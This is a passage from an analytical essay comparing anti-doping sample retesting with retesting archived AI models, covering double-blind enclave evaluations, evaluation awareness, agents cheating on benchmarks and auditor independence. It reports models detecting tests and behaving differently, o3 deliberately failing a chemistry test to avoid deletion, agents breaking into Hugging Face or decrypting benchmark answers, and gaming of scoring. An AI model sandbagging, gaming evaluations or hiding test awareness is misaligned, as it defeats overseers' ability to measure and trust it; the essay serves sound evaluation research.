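Leaked questions do less damage to the retest of a stored model than to later tests. If the developer deposited a hash of the snapshot before the evaluator wrote the test, nobody can train that snapshot on the questions without changing the hash. But the developer can still train its next model on them. An evaluator who will use one undisclosed test on both old and new models should therefore protect the questions even when testing the old model first. The safest way to do this is to run the snapshot on computers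 that the developer does not control.

Developers have good reasons to object to that, since whoever runs the model could steal it. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. The developer has information it wants to keep private, P(M), and needs certain information from the evaluator, R(M). The evaluator has P(E) and R(E). The problem arises when both of these overlaps contain something:

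P(M) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(M)

The evaluator may want to inspect the weights, which the developer wants to protect. The developer may want to watch the evaluator's work to check that it follows the agreed rules, but watching would reveal the test questions.

The proposal describes three ways to keep the test secret from the developer and the model secret from the evaluator. A trusted intermediary could see both the model and the test and tell each side only what it needs to know, roughly as an accredited doping laboratory does. The developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography could in principle prove that the developer had not recorded the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that achieved this. Existing schemes for private audits mostly protected the developer and let it see the test. Bucknall and colleagues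 thought the third option, protected areas on chips, was promising, although an early demonstration could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind put the hardware approach into practice in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. The partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The test ran in a protected area of Google's cloud, which hid the weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google.

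A system of this kind generally works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions. Each keeps its own key.
2. The protected computer loads a program that both sides have approved, and its hardware signs a statement identifying the program.
3. Each side checks the statement and releases its key only to that program.
4. The program decrypts the model and the questions, runs the test, and sends out only the results that both sides agreed to share.

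In WADA's double-blind checks on laboratories, a laboratory does not know which of its samples is the test. "Double-blind" has a different meaning here, because Google knew that a test was taking place but could not read it.

The protection depends on the hardware and the approved program. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so an evaluator who distrusts the company might prefer someone else's computers. The results can also leak information about the test. If a developer is allowed to submit many versions of a model and see each score, it can keep the version that scores highest without reading a single question. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk.

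### What a private test leaves open

Encrypting a test can also hide its flaws. The questions could be too easy, the answer key could contain mistakes, or the test could measure general knowledge when the evaluator claims it measures the ability to build a weapon. Someone other than the evaluator has to examine the questions and try them on models whose abilities are known. Højmark and colleagues similarly tried their method on models trained to please a known party.

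A double-blind run does not by itself show that the model in the protected area is the one the public used. Developers have a commercial reason to submit a safer version for testing and sell a more useful one. To rule this out, the evaluator needs a hash deposited on release day and answers recorded from the public service. A double-blind run also does not prevent a model from recognising a test, or show that the questions had not leaked some other way.

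An evaluator who can't inspect a model's weights may miss abilities that a closer examination would find. In a sealed environment, an agent that needs the internet, other programs or 50 million tokens is also harder to test than a model that answers a list of questions. A low score could therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test setup didn't elicit it.

A developer that gets a bad result will want to see the questions, as Andrus Veerpalu wanted to see the data behind his growth hormone test. Disclosing the questions would make them useless for testing future models, so the evaluator could keep a reserve of similar questions and disclose only those the model has already answered. If the evaluator deposited a hash of the whole test beforehand, the developer could check later that nobody had changed the questions or the marking rules after seeing the answers.

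## Where the comparison with AI fails

Hashes and sealed tests can protect an AI retest from tampering, but AI models still differ from urine samples. Most of the differences weaken the case for copying anti-doping practice, though a few make models easier to retest than athletes' samples.

### A published list and an undefined ability

Doping laboratories test samples against the Prohibited List and published decision limits, while AI evaluators have nothing similar. Developers and governments agree that a model should not help someone make a biological weapon, but not on which tasks would show that it can or what score is too high.

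A low score is also hard to interpret. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to the configuration tested unless it specifies the elicitation. It cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use.

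Sport has a milder version of both problems. A negative test does not show that an athlete is clean, and the Prohibited List has open-ended entries for substances that resemble the named ones, so officials can act against an unlisted designer steroid. An AI regulator could likewise define an ability by a set of tasks, fix the tools, token budget and number of attempts, and set a limit on the score. The limit would be partly arbitrary, but the developer and the evaluator would at least be arguing about the same measurement. This approach works less well for a model that scores just under the limit, because the score shows only how the model did on that test, whereas a chemist who finds a synthetic steroid has found the banned substance itself.

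### Harm that nobody can recall

When a retest reveals doping, the IOC can take back the medal and give it to another athlete, but a late finding about a model cannot undo an attack the model has already helped with. If the developer has published the weights, the finding may not prevent later attacks either.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. At that rate, a retest six months after release would come after about 18 million downloads,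 although many would be repeats.

Users can also retrain an open model to remove its protections, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models altered in this way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line. If developers discover the danger only after release, the framework offers them only "ecosystem-level responses", which rely on the people who host, adapt and use the copies.

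A late result is still useful. A developer can withdraw a closed model, or add safeguards to a successor trained in a similar way. If the model is open, the people who may have to defend against it learn of the risk. Late results don't fully repair the harm in sport either, since Ella Nelson never got to run in the Rio final. But a sports body can reasonably wait nine years for a better method, whereas an AI evaluator should retest within weeks or months, while the developer can still act. For open-weight models, the most important test is the one before release. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing these models in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses before they give up control.

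### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a urine sample stays the same when a chemist opens the bottle. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a real need or was meant to assess the model. The record's score is:

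P(test) = number of "test" answers ÷ number of questions

The study then calculates the AUROC, which is the chance that a random test record scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Anthropic has released several models since, so its current ones may well do better. Constantin reported similar awareness in Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

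These scores depend on which records the judges saw. The model that produced a real record accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the records seemed, and every judge found Claude's records the most natural. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on recognition, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The upper bound assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

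Models often detect a test without mentioning it in their output. According to IAPS, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A drop in such mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model detects fewer tests. Forkast reports a drop of this kind at OpenAI, from 43% of samples for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

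Anthropic has looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

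The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. For the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task measured behaviour cut the model's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. According to Bharadwaj, Goodfire and UK AISI found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer.

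OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models studied making worse safety decisions in tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did, and the right purpose and a wrong one moved the results in opposite directions. If this holds more widely, evaluators gain more by hiding the purpose of a test than by hiding that a test is taking place. Testing for CERA worked similarly, since riders knew that they were giving samples but not what the laboratory could detect.

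Most of these studies concern behaviour, but awareness of being tested can also distort tests of ability. IAPS describes a chemistry test in which a hidden note told OpenAI's o3 that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed.

Tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if it can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 10% of tasks. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 2% of tests and 9% of real tasks.

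The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method reuses the openings of real conversations, which OpenAI says seems to significantly reduce models' awareness of being tested. But OpenAI notes that companies usually cannot share private conversations with outside evaluators, so the method mainly helps developers test their own models. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing descriptions of particular tests from training data. This resembles keeping a doping test secret, though Cam admits that the case for the proposal rests heavily on intuition.

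A stored model cannot have trained on a test written after its training ended, and an evaluator can run one copy with a clue that it is being tested and another without, then measure the difference in behavior. But a task from 2030 may look strange to a model trained in 2027, so the evaluator may have to recreate the software and websites of 2027.

### Models that look for the answers

Unlike a urine sample, an AI agent can study the test it is given. In doping, it is the athletes and their helpers who study the tests. METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a separate case in which a model recognised a web-search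 benchmark and decrypted the answers.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test transcripts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has set it up. Some models found solutions online, and others gamed the automatic scoring. The share of transcripts in which a model succeeded by cheating ranged from at least 0.1% on one coding benchmark to at least 4.8% on an internal hacking benchmark.

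This kind of cheating raises a score, so in a dangerous capability assessment it produces false alarms, whereas deliberate failure hides a real danger. The alarm may not be entirely false, because a model that breaks into a scoring system has shown some skill at hacking. Evaluators can reduce the problem by cutting the model off from the internet and stating the rules clearly. Hamin and Edelman also recommend using AI tools to help read transcripts for signs of cheating, and their own search shows that this can work long after the test.

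### Who controls the test

In sport, a few regulators decide when to test thousands of athletes and which laboratory to use. In AI, a few rich companies build the most capable models and often run the tests themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "checking their own homework". Its survey of outside testing at the end of 2025 found that such testing was voluntary and involved only a few developers. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and those with more relied on a company's goodwill for that access and sometimes for funding.

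METR's work on the July incident shows how this can affect even a careful evaluator. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that knowing the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Doping laboratories don't face this pressure because they don't need athletes to invite them back.

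Government testers also rely on developers' cooperation. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has agreements with those three companies and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards for these evaluations, and any improvements they make in response are voluntary.

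The small number of developers also makes regulation easier. Anti-doping officials have to choose which of thousands of samples to retest, while a regulator could test every leading AI model released in a year. A company that expects to be in business in ten years may take a delayed penalty more seriously than an athlete close to retirement, provided the penalty is large enough to matter.

Anti-doping testers have faced powerful opponents too. A frontier developer that runs its own tests is more like the Russian sports system, with its own laboratory, than like a single athlete, so the lessons of Sochi and Moscow, such as keeping copies out of the tested side's control, apply more directly than the rules for collecting urine. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar warning from financial auditing, citing the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn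 most of their income from a few large clients. They propose that AI auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer.

### Missing institutions

AI has no counterpart to CAS and no network of laboratories accredited to assess dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors.

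Some narrower schemes have begun. Singapore planned to launch a programme in the third quarter of 2026 to accredit firms that test AI systems used in fields such as healthcare and hiring (GovInsider, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, 2026). In August, CREST, a cybersecurity accreditation body, introduced a standard for firms that test the security of AI systems (Tarre, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, 2026). Both schemes check whether a tester is competent, but neither is designed to find out whether a model could help build a weapon.

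Athletes accept the Code and the authority of CAS when they join a federation or enter an event, though the European Court of Human Rights recognised in Claudia Pechstein's case that such consent is not entirely free. A company can train a model without joining anything, and the EU code of practice applies only to developers that sign it. But legislators do not need a company's consent. The European Commission can already demand access to a model and fine its developer, which can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Governments can also require audits of the AI systems they buy.

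Law is a weaker substitute for the World Anti-Doping Code across borders. A skier banned under the Code cannot avoid the ban by competing in another country, but a developer outside the EU can publish weights that Europeans then download. National courts may also disagree about how much of a secret test a developer is entitled to see, a question the Court of Arbitration for Sport has not fully settled even for athletes.

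### Abilities that grow after release

An athlete cannot add a drug to a sealed sample, but people can make a released model more capable without changing its weights, by giving it better tools and instructions. Anyone with the weights can also retrain it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Testing a stored copy of the model exactly as it ran on release day may therefore understate the danger the model poses now.

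Testing the old weights with both the original tools and current ones deals with much of this. But no test can include tools that don't exist yet, so a low score needs an expiry condition. An evaluator might certify a model for a certain token budget and set of tools, then withdraw the certificate when better tools become widely available. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true.

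### What makes AI easier to retest

Unlike a urine sample, a model's weights do not run out or decay, as long as someone maintains the files and the software that runs them. Several laboratories can run the same test on identical copies, and if their results differ, that points to differences in method or settings, or to chance. If the developer disputes the result, its own expert can repeat the test. Andrus Veerpalu's experts could not do that with his blood because WADA would not give them the test kits.

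Copies of models also allow fairer comparisons between years. The number of positives from Beijing, London and Rio depended on which samples officials chose to retest, but an AI evaluator could run the same test on every model in an archive. The results could still mislead, because newer models may be better at recognising the test.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine and alter its internal activity. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the signals linked to evaluation awareness changed how the model behaved. An evaluator could use this method to check whether a good result depends on the model recognising the test. IAPS wants independent evaluators to have this kind of access, which they lack.

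Sport limits sample storage to ten years partly to protect athletes' medical privacy. Privacy is less of an obstacle to storing models, although their weights can contain personal information from the training data.

The table shows which parts of the sporting practice an AI regulator could adopt.

| Element of the sporting practice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | Transferable | Weights are cheap to store and do not decay |
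| Chain of custody | Transferable with changes | A hash reveals later changes, but someone must check that the stored model is the one people used |
| A and B samples | Transferable with changes | Exact copies can replace the B sample, but each copy could be stolen |
| Undisclosed tests | Transferable with changes | The developer may record the questions, and the model may recognise the test |
| Testing without notice | Transferable with changes | An ordinary account allows surprise tests, but only with the safeguards on |
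| Retesting with newer methods | Transferable with changes | The evaluator must separate the effects of a new test from those of better elicitation |
| Published list and decision limits | Transferable with changes | A limit has meaning only for a specified test and elicitation method |
| Accredited laboratories | Transferable with changes | Existing schemes do not cover dangerous capability assessments |
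| Limitation period | Transferable with changes | EU fines already have one, but no rule makes developers keep the model for that long |
| Anonymous samples | Not transferable | A model's style and answers can reveal who made it |
| Strict liability | Not transferable | Having a dangerous ability is not in itself an offence, and an evaluator may discover it only with later tools |
| Consent by joining a sport | Not transferable | Developers can work without joining anything, so the duty has to come from law or contract |
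| Appeal to CAS | Not transferable | No tribunal has authority over developers worldwide, so national and EU courts must hear disputes |
| Disqualifying past results | Not transferable | Nobody can undo the harm or recall published weights |
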